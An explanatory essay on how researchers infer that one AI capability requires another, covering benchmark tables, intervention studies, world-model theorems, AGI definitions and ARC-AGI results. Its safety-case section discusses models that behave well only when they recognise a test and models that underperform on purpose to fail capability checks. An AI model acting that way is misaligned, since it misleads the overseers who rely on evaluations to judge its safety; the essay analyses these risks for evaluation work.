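The students' results are harder to explain by chance. Their ratio is 0.936 and their accuracy is 0.796. If they slipped at random at that accuracy, they would pass all of 16 prerequisites less than 3% of the time. But students attempt only some of the questions, and Cui and colleagues don't explain how they count the rest. The high ratio suggests that the count excludes prerequisites a student never attempted. If so, students have fewer chances to slip than models, which answer every question. Someone who passes each prerequisite with a probability of 0.936 would pass all of five about 72% of the time,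 close to the students' 73%. The gap between 48% and 73% could therefore come largely from the number of prerequisites counted.

That wouldn't explain why the students' ratio is so far above their accuracy. Strong students supply more of the correct answers, but with the accuracies that Cui and colleagues report for low, medium and high groups (0.64, 0.80 and 0.89), and about 0.97 for the top tenth, this would raise the ratio only to about 0.81. Prerequisite questions may be easier than average, or students may move on to harder topics only after doing well on simpler ones. Students may also really need the prerequisites to answer the later questions. One could check this by comparing students' accuracy on the same prerequisites when they get the later question right and when they get it wrong. A large difference between students of similar ability would be evidence of dependence.

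Errors in matching questions to concepts add noise. In a check of 400 questions, 79% of the matches were correct. If errors are independent, both questions in a pair are matched correctly only about 63% of the time, so more than a third of the supposed prerequisites may be based on an incorrect match. These errors are unlikely to explain the difference between students and models, since they affect both groups and the difference is about as large in the checked set.

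Cui and colleagues also consider whether models share a structure of their own. If they do, a stronger model should answer nearly everything that a weaker one can. On a scale from 0 (the overlap expected by chance) to 1 (complete overlap), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.38, while groups of students scored close to 1. But a group of students counted as knowing a question if more than half of its members' answers were right. Averaging over many students removes individual slips, and the models' results were not averaged this way. Comparing single students with single models would be fairer.

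### Producing what a model cannot judge

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues proposed that AI models don't need to be able to recognise a good answer in order to write one, though most people would assume this ability is a prerequisite. People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. Models train directly on expert work, so they may learn to produce it without first understanding it.

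West and colleagues compared models such as GPT-4 with people at producing text and images. They tested understanding by asking both to pick the right answer from several candidates, or to answer questions about what a model had produced. The models sometimes did better than people at producing but consistently did worse at understanding.

A violating case would be a model that reliably produces good answers but can't tell them from bad ones. A model that is better than people at producing answers and worse at recognising them doesn't qualify, because it may still do both well. Suppose it produces correct answers 90% of the time and recognises them 85% of the time, while people score 80% and 95%. The model has both abilities. Choosing among close alternatives may also be harder than writing an answer, in which case the comparison reflects the difficulty of the tests more than what production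 requires.

Later studies came closer by using the same questions for both tasks. In 2024, Juhyun Oh and colleagues found that models were worse at grading answers to trivia questions than at answering the same questions. Mancoridis and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which models produced an example of a concept and later judged it. GPT-4o's inconsistency score of 0.64 means that it rejected about a third of its own examples. But some of those examples were bad and the model was right to reject them, so only its rejections of good examples would count against the requirement.

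On the same measure, o3-mini rejected fewer than 2% of its examples. Unlike GPT-4o, o3-mini reasons at length before answering, so GPT-4o may have had the ability to judge the examples but not used it. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it judges each example. If it then judged them correctly, the original test had missed an ability the model already had.

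## Supplying or removing the prerequisite

A claim that reasoning requires retrieval is about what would happen to a model's reasoning if its retrieval got better or disappeared. A table of passes and failures can't show this, because it only shows which capabilities occur together. Interventions test the claim more directly. Researchers supply or remove the supposed prerequisite, X, and measure what happens to the capability that may depend on it, Y. Because they compare a model with itself on the same questions, neither its general ability nor the difficulty of the test of Y can explain the difference.

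Supplying X to a model that lacks it shows whether that lack was limiting Y. Removing X from a model that has Y shows whether Y remains without it, so only removal can produce a violating case. Most experiments supply X because putting an answer in a prompt is much easier than removing an ability from a network.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities for individual cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that Y would have failed without X, given that X was present and Y succeeded. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that Y would have succeeded with X, given that X was absent and Y failed.

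Both are matters of degree, unlike a strict requirement. If Y requires X within a class of systems, the probability of necessity is 1 for every system in that class that has Y. A probability of 0.3 in one model means that 30% of that model's successes would have been failures without X. Even a probability of 1 in that model would not show that other models need X.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 reasoning questions right unaided, and 80 right when researchers give it the relevant facts. At least 20 answers must have changed from wrong to right. As many as 40 could have, if the facts also caused the model to miss 20 questions it had got right unaided. The facts were therefore necessary for between 20 and 40 of the 80 successes (25% to 50%), and sufficient to correct between 20 and 40 of the 40 failures (50% to 100%). If the facts never turn a right answer wrong, the lower figures are exact.

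Medical researchers often have to settle for such bounds because a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. Evaluators can ask a model the same question with and without the prerequisite and count how often its answer changes, but they need to run each version several times because a model's answers also vary by chance.

### Supplied answers in CADET

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, from a team at Google DeepMind, turns these quantities into scores for models that handle images and text. Its benchmark, CADET, splits ten tasks into 46 unit tasks, each targeting one capability. In one task, a model must add up the dice in a picture. The unit tasks are finding the dice, recognising the top face of each, counting the dots on it, and adding the totals.

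Before asking a question, the researchers include each prerequisite question with its correct answer, include it with a wrong answer, or leave it out. When a correct answer concerns a location, they also mark that location on the image. They draw most wrong answers at random, but choose wrong numbers close to the true value.

The N-Score measures how much success a model loses when one answer is missing and it has all the others. The S-Score measures how much failure disappears when it has that answer and no others:

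N = (accuracy with all answers − accuracy with all but X) / (accuracy with all answers)

S = (accuracy with only X − accuracy with no answers) / (1 − accuracy with no answers)

Negative values count as zero. N and S are lower bounds on the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency, respectively, for the same reason as in the 100-question example. The team also calculates versions of the scores that use wrong answers.

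In one CADET task, a model has to put images from several viewpoints in the order they were taken. Accuracy was 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the model received the correct camera viewpoints, so the S-Score for viewpoints is (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38 / 0.73 = 0.52. Supplying the viewpoints corrected at least 52% of the failures. It could have corrected up to 89% (0.65 / 0.73) if it also made the model fail every item it got right without help.

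### Which prerequisites made a difference

Twelve models answered the questions. Average accuracy on the unit tasks that have prerequisites was:

| Type of unit task | No answers supplied | Correct answers supplied | Wrong answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59.0% | 79.6% | 44.6% |
| Spatial | 55.6% | 67.1% | 43.9% |
| Temporal | 46.0% | 61.4% | 41.4% |
| Cognitive | 40.6% | 72.1% | 44.5% |

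Without help, models did worst on cognitive tasks, such as counting and working out causes. Supplying correct prerequisites moved these tasks from last place to second and removed 54% of the errors, by the paper's count. Many of the failures evidently began at earlier steps rather than in the reasoning itself. But supplying the earlier answers can also leave the model very little to do. If it is told the number of dots on each die, for example, it only has to add them. On spatial and temporal tasks, correct prerequisites removed little more than a quarter of the errors.

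Supplying the single most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them, though this figure may be slightly too high if the team used the same results to pick that prerequisite. The most helpful prerequisite was rarely the one models were worst at. In the image-ordering task, for example, models were least accurate at identifying interactions, but supplying the viewpoints helped most. Across tasks that averaged about five prerequisites, supplying the most helpful one gave 76% of the full gain, while supplying the one models were worst at gave only 36%. An evaluator who attributes a failure to the lowest-scoring prerequisite will therefore often be wrong.

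The scores also bear on whether tasks are conjunctive. If a task needs every component and a model is weak at several, withholding one answer should hurt performance a lot (a high N-Score), and supplying only one should help little (a low S-Score). Almost no prerequisites in CADET show this pattern. In a task that involves counting notes in sheet music, for example, the perceptual prerequisites had S-Scores of 0.51 to 0.59 and N-Scores of only 0.04 to 0.16.

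### Why a supplied answer is not a capability

Those low N-Scores don't show that a model can count notes without recognising them. Leaving an answer out of the prompt doesn't remove the ability from the model. A model that already recognises notes perfectly well loses nothing, so its N-Score is zero even if the task is impossible without that ability. The other answers in the prompt may also make up for the missing one. For example, a model given the number of dots on each die doesn't need the positions of the dice. The paper acknowledges that a genuine prerequisite can score low on both measures for reasons like these.

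A high N-Score is more informative because it means the model couldn't reliably work out the answer itself and the other answers didn't make up for it.

Supplying a wrong answer partly measures how much the model relies on its prompt, although it may seem closer to removing the prerequisite. In the note-counting task, one wrong answer about a perceptual prerequisite turned 27% to 73% of the successes into failures, far more than a missing answer did. A model that ignored the wrong answer and looked at the page would have kept all of those successes.

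On cognitive tasks, wrong answers raised the scores of 10 of the 12 models. One likely reason is that each answer came with its question, and the questions show how to break the task into steps. In a follow-up with two models, supplying only the questions raised average accuracy from 53% to 58%, and adding the correct written answers raised it to 71%. Some wrong answers may also have helped because they were nearly right. For example, if the true count is 5, an estimate of 6 is more useful than no estimate.

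The dependencies are assumptions. The team drew one graph per task, used it for every model, and listed a prerequisite wherever they judged that a question needed its information. They don't claim the graphs are complete. A model that fails even when given the answer to every listed prerequisite may be weak at the target capability, or it may lack a prerequisite that nobody listed.

### Telling a model where its error is

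Earlier researchers supplied models with a single missing prerequisite. Language models in 2023 were bad at correcting their own reasoning and often changed right answers to wrong ones. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) divided the task into finding an error and fixing it.

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one example, a model sorting four words leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the first mistake or recognising that there was none, but it was right only 53% of the time. When they told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five tasks.

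This is good evidence that failing to find errors was limiting self-correction, but weaker evidence that the model was good at fixing them. Knowing which step is wrong rules out the first attempt at that step, so even a fairly random second attempt would sometimes help.

Scores on the error-finding test also depended on the prompt. On logical deduction problems, GPT-4 found 68% of the mistakes when it gave a yes or no for each step, but 10% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On problems about tracking shuffled objects, writing out its reasoning raised the score from 65% to 91%. An evaluator's conclusion about whether GPT-4 had the prerequisite could therefore depend heavily on which prompt they used.

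Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier that located errors better than a prompted large model did. Self-correction may therefore require something to find the error, but not necessarily the language model itself, much as Swartz's Walkman needs a power source but not batteries specifically.

Supplying a presumed prerequisite can also make little difference. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first error in a student's solution when also given a correct solution. According to its title, they could not, so their failure must have had some cause besides not knowing the solution. Both studies are too old to show what current models can do.

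### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

A model that solves short problems but fails long ones may be unable to plan, or it may know what to do but make mistakes carrying out the steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates these two explanations by supplying everything else, so that the model only has to carry out the steps.

In one experiment, models were given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This setup gave the model the knowledge it needed and told it what to do at each step. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, so knowing what to do and being able to do it once were not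 sufficient for doing it repeatedly.

Small errors can add up to a result like this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a required success rate of s = 0.5, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. Most component tests would barely distinguish these two models, but on a 200-step task the first would succeed 13% of the time and the second 82%. When a model passes the test of X and fails a long test of Y, it may only need to do X more reliably, in which case whether X is sufficient depends on the pass mark.

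But the error rate in these results wasn't constant. It rose as the models went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, apparently because seeing mistakes presented as their own made the models more likely to make new ones.

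Models that reason before answering didn't have this second problem and lasted much longer. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, against 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their experiment shows that a model can fail at long tasks even when it doesn't have to plan, but not that execution explains the failures those researchers studied on longer puzzles, where the models also had to plan. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models followed the right plan for many steps of these puzzles before going wrong. This is suggestive, but a model can get the early steps right without being able to work out the rest.

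### Training the component first

Training can give a model the capability itself, whereas an answer in a prompt helps with only one question. In the simplest design, researchers teach X to one of two copies of a model, then train both on Y. If only the copy with X learns Y, learning Y may require X. If the other copy also learns Y, but more slowly, X is helpful but not required.

Researchers often use the weaker standard because they want to train models efficiently. Skill-It, a 2023 method for choosing training data, treats one skill as preparation for another if a model trained on both can learn the second with no more total data than a model trained on the second alone. This helps when planning a training run, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn the second skill without the first. A failure to learn is also hard to interpret, because another training method may succeed, as one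 did for multiplication.

Learning the components doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, either. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied skills in the form of 20 learned input vectors, which researchers place before a question to make an unchanged model perform an operation. One skill shifts digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

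The models nearly always applied each skill correctly on its own. When researchers added two skills to the same question, the models performed both operations correctly at most 7.6% of the time on average. When the models applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The separate call supplied the intermediate result, but it also gave the models more computation, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two they needed.

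The researchers then trained each skill alongside other learned skills. On two of the models, median accuracy on combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. But when they replaced the partner skill with vectors trained separately on the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Two versions of a skill can therefore pass the same test of X but differ greatly in how much they help with Y. At least for artificial skills like these, "the model has X" may be too coarse a description to predict anything about Y.

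### Disabling parts of a network

Removing capability X requires changing the model's internals. Researchers look for the part of the network that does X, disable it and measure Y. If the model can still do Y, it may have another way of doing X.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* shows that restoring something can have a very different effect from removing it. In cases where adding a second skill had stopped the first from working, the researchers copied the network's internal state from a run in which the first skill still worked into the failing run. This raised accuracy on the combination by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models.

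The reverse experiment used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal state, to find the values that best revealed the first skill at work. It then replaced up to 256 of these values with their averages. The skill worked as well as before in all 32 cases. So those values contained information about the skill, but the skill didn't depend on it being there. The first experiment replaced a whole internal state, while this one changed only some of its values, so the two aren't exact opposites.

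The successful transplants are also ambiguous, because 12 of the 19 may have supplied most of the solution, as CADET's prompts sometimes do, and not just the missing skill. In those 12 cases, the donor run had already performed a second operation, and the donor's answer determined the right answer to the failing question. In one type of case, each digit of the donor's answer was the complement of the digit the model needed.

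The researchers stopped the models from reading the second skill's vectors, which might have restored the first skill, but it stayed lost in all 22 cases. Blocking the vectors left an empty gap of 20 positions between the first skill and the digits. In a separate test, a gap like that disabled 63 of 66 skills with no second skill present. The gap alone could therefore have kept the first skill from returning, so the researchers couldn't tell from this experiment whether the second skill's content mattered.

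Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked at larger capabilities. Like Hanna and colleagues, they searched for the circuit behind each of ten tasks, including sums and subject–verb agreement. In the main analysis, a circuit was the 2.5% of connections that most affected the answer. They then tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. They ran the model on a question, kept that circuit as it was, and gave every other connection the values it would have on a "corrupted" question with a different answer. The measure is

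F = (score with the circuit − corrupted score) / (normal score − corrupted score).

If the normal score is 10, the corrupted score is 2 and the circuit alone gives 8, then F is 0.75. Circuits for sums in digits and sums in words were largely interchangeable, but those for arithmetic and grammar generally were not, which suggests that the five models handle arithmetic and grammar mostly separately.

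To work out 6 + 2 × 5, a person has to know that 2 × 5 comes first, but models may not need to. The larger models were almost perfect at naming the part to calculate first, but the circuit they used for this could not do the arithmetic, and the arithmetic circuit could not fully identify which part came first. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models rely on memorised results or a collection of rules of thumb, instead of parsing the expression and then calculating as people do.

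They may be right, but the test shows only whether a circuit is *enough* for another task. A petrol car can't run on its battery alone, yet it needs the battery to start. To find out whether arithmetic depends on the parsing circuit, researchers would have to disable only that circuit and see whether the model can still add and multiply.

The experiment also did not remove the models' grasp of language. The corrupted questions closely resemble the originals: "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet", for instance, and in word problems only the numbers change. The connections outside the circuit were still processing ordinary English, so it remains unclear whether arithmetic in these models requires that processing.

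### A model without a stage for speech sounds

Some models are built without the component in question, so researchers don't have to remove it. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used one such model, LLaVA 1.6, to study how people name pictures. According to a long-standing theory, people first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, which handles images and text, chooses among written fragments of words and has no stage for assembling sounds.

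Yang and colleagues added random noise to LLaVA's connections until it made mistakes, then compared it with 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke and had named the same 175 pictures. For each of eight types of response, they checked whether the pictures that tended to produce it in patients also tended to produce it in the model. They expected a match for errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not for "formal" errors (real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat") or neologisms (invented words unlike the target).

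| Response | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | 0.32 |
| Related in sound (formal) | 0.11 |
| Neologism | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are not significantly different from zero, as predicted. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people have a separate stage for sounds.

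Nonwords that sound like the target complicate this pattern, because they matched even though they also involve sound. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for them, and explain the match afterwards by saying that the difficulty of choosing the word determines which pictures produce nonwords. A mismatch would have fitted the theory at least as well. The true values for the two groups could also be close, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors).

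The study does contain a more direct argument about necessity. LLaVA has no sound stage, yet it made errors related to the target in both meaning and sound, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, a sound stage is not necessary for producing them. LLaVA also made formal errors, though on different pictures, so a sound stage is not necessary for those either. Neither result shows how people produce such errors, because LLaVA is a different kind of system.

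Every model in the study lacks a sound stage, so the study doesn't show what would happen if one had it. Yang and colleagues propose adding a module trained on speech. If the model then began to make formal errors on the same pictures as patients do, and an otherwise identical model without the module didn't, the lack of a sound stage would be a much more convincing explanation for the mismatch.

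## Ruling a capability out because a prerequisite is missing

If capability Y requires capability X, a system without X can't have Y. Evaluators use this inference when testing Y itself would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The logic is sound, but either premise may be wrong. The system may have X even though it failed the test, or there may be a way to have Y without X.

The chance that the system has Y after all has an upper bound:

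P(Y) ≤ P(X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X)

Every probability here is conditional on the failed test. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a system that has X certainly has Y too. If there is a 10% chance that the test missed X, and a 10% chance that a system without X can still do Y, the bound is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. A capability that evaluators have "ruled out" could therefore still be present almost one time in five. If only half of the systems with X also have Y, the figure falls to 14%.

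A 19% risk of error may be fine for a company choosing between two chatbots, but not for someone deciding whether a model could cause a disaster. To bring the bound below 1%, each of the two errors would have to be about 0.5%.

Finding a second missing prerequisite can strengthen the case that the system lacks Y. If the system also lacks Z, another prerequisite for Y, then Y can be present only if both arguments fail. The chance of that is about 3.6% if the error rates are the same and the errors are independent. Often they won't be independent, since a model that underperforms on purpose could fail both tests while having both capabilities.

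### Estimating the two errors

The chance that a model has X after failing the test depends on how common X is among comparable models, as well as on the test's slip rate, which is the share of models with X that fail. Suppose the slip rate is 5% and every model without X fails. If half of comparable models have X, a model that fails has about a 5% chance of having it. If 90% have X, the chance is 31%, because out of every 100 models, an average of 4.5 fail despite having X and 10 fail without it. Surprising failures by strong models are therefore the most worth checking. A second failure on an independent retest would reduce the 31% to about 2%.

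The chance that a model has Y without X depends on the grounds for believing that Y requires X, which may be benchmark data, an analysis of the task, or a proof.

The relevant benchmark results here are those of models that lack X. Suppose again that evaluators test 60 models and none passes Y while failing X. If 30 of the models fail X, the 95% upper limit on the share of such models that have Y is about 10%. If only three fail X, that limit is 63%, and the bound on P(Y) rises from 19% to 67%. Even 30 failures may be misleading, because models that fail X tend to be weak at everything. They provide little evidence about the kind of model people are most likely to argue about, a new one that is excellent in general but happens to lack X.

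An analysis of the task carries over to new models more easily, but its reliability depends on how completely the analyst has listed the possible ways to achieve Y. A proof covers every way, including those nobody has thought of, so under its assumptions the chance of having Y without X is zero. The remaining doubts are whether the real system satisfies those assumptions and whether the test measures the same X that the proof defines.

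### A proof that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of such a proof. It shows that agents with a certain kind of general competence must learn a world model, which is an internal model of how their environment behaves. Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent behaviour requires one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can react to what it senses without representing it.

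In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. An agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes, such as a robot destroying itself. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

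Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

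The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. Before pushing it ten times, the robot moves left to bet that the door will open at most r times, or right to bet that it will open more than r times. It succeeds if its bet is correct. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so an optimal robot goes right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. Someone who sees only this switch can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers a model of the whole environment.

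An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for the door is within about 7 percentage points of the true probability. For an event with a 1% probability, the error can be up to 1.5 points, which is more than the probability being estimated. A competent agent may therefore contain almost no information about rare events, including disasters.

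Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the competence assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. The result may therefore hold beyond the conditions the proof assumes.

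However, this doesn't hold for every agent. A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is best, even if it doesn't know how likely that action is to work. Nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its behaviour. A missing world model therefore wouldn't rule out competence at one-step goals.

### Using the theorem in reverse

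The theorem covers agents of any design, and it implies that a language model that became general in this sense would have learned a world model along the way. It therefore doesn't support the argument that language models can't become general agents because they aren't built with world models.

The published proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need". The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. So an agent may still be general even if researchers look inside it and find nothing that resembles a world model. The method in the proof is a more reliable test, but it uses the same goals that define competence. An agent that does badly on them has failed a direct test of Y, so testing for X adds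 little.

The meaning of "world model" also matters. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term that include video generators and learned simulators. A model that produces videos in which objects vanish lacks a world model in one sense, but the theorem is about transition probabilities. Definitions matter for the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 too, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. According to Richens and colleagues, it actually shows that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act randomly, and a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

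*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. It also showed that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough for a non-random agent, and that the error then shrinks faster as goals get deeper.

The theorem's extension to agents that can't see the full state covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent only needs to know the odds when it places its bet. After its first move, it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach every state. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying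 world. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. This is a serious limit, because most real tasks have deadlines.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the more realistic assumption that an agent performs well on average, not on every goal. Its theorems imply that an agent that can't see everything needs memory that works like a set of beliefs about its situation.

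*World Models in Pieces* (2026) is more cautious. If an agent falls short of the required competence on some goals, its behaviour would look competent under some incorrect world model, so the recovered model may be wrong. The paper argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical points, and proposes certifying their world models there. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the theorem's class of goals "feels unnatural". It studies agents that maximise a single reward and finds that they need only part of the information about their environment. Many useful or dangerous systems may be closer to these agents than to the theorem's general agents, and a gap in such a system's world model rules out only the tasks that require the missing information.

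### Inability arguments in safety cases

AI developers have used reverse inferences to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a safety case could contain: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, and credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

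One way to argue that a model lacks a capability is to show that it lacks a prerequisite for it. For example, a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it must be able to recognise a test. This requires a form of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The argument is that a model without situational awareness can't adopt this strategy, so its good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

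Ruling out a capability because a prerequisite is missing was a reasonable argument in 2024. The requirement comes mostly from the task itself, and testing for a precursor is safer than waiting for the dangerous capability to appear. It also gives some warning, because a model can have the precursor without yet having the dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called inability arguments relatively well established and a useful starting point. But it also expected them to stop being central once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds, and treated developing other arguments as essential.

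The premise that models lack situational awareness has since become very hard to defend, because recent models often remark during a test that they may be in one.

A model's remarks that it may be in a test don't show that it can tell tests from ordinary use. If it were equally suspicious in both, it would have no way to behave differently in tests. Measuring that ability also requires knowing how often the model is suspicious when nobody is testing it. But to argue that the model lacks the ability, one has to show that it *can't* tell the difference, which is hard when it regularly raises the possibility of a test. When P(X) is high, the upper bound on P(Y) is also high, however strictly Y requires X.

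Without the premise that the model is unaware of tests, a safety case has to rely more on control or trustworthiness. Other inability arguments may also weaken, because a model that suspects it is being tested may perform differently, which makes its failures less reliable signs of what it can't do. Losing the premise is not evidence that the model is dangerous, since awareness of tests is not sufficient for misusing that awareness.

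### Weak components and general intelligence

People also use missing prerequisites to argue that current systems fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It divides this standard into ten components, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each component counts for 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. The paper treats a system's weak components as bottlenecks that limit the whole system.

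By this definition, a system that can't store long-term memories isn't AGI, however good it is at everything else. The inference is safe because the requirement is part of the definition, but for the same reason it is no evidence about which jobs the system can't do.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for its speed, as if the two were unrelated. This is a fair criticism of the score. If weak components are bottlenecks, the component scores shouldn't be added together, because a sum lets strong components make up for weak ones.

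*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages that penalise weak components to different degrees. Three familiar members of that family give these results:

| Ten component scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Nine at 0.9 and one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The paper justifies the penalty by arguing that an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person's general functioning. This may not hold for AI systems. Even in people, a severe deficiency can leave other abilities intact. Patient HM could no longer form lasting memories, which must have ruled out many jobs, but few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. An AI system can also keep notes or search its past conversations. Reynolds regards this as faking persistence, but for many practical purposes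 it matters only whether the system can use the information later. There is little evidence from AI models. When Zhou and colleagues predicted success on benchmark questions, the arithmetic and geometric means did about equally well.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) partly defends the psychometric approach, praising the definition for building on a century of test construction and for specifying whom the AI has to match. But it points out that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. So a system that reasons well only when asked to might count as either having the component or lacking it.

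The human standard can also be stricter than it looks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with samples of people on ten faculties, and one of its hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten. Half of the people in a sample score below the median on any one faculty, so at least half would fail to match that profile. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would match it. A below-median score on a single faculty is therefore a poor reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent, because the same reasoning would rule out most people.

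### ARC-AGI as a hurdle

The ARC-AGI tests set a single requirement for AGI instead of a list of components. ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so an AGI by this definition must be able to as well. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a system that fails under fair conditions is not an AGI.

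In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported seemingly decisive failures, with scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored poorly that summer, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the test's software. With settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

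OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of set-up. These are the scores from September for GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal's December report for the others:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

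GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness also fell to 17.5% at low reasoning effort. Ruling out a capability based on that score would have been a claim about only one configuration of the model.

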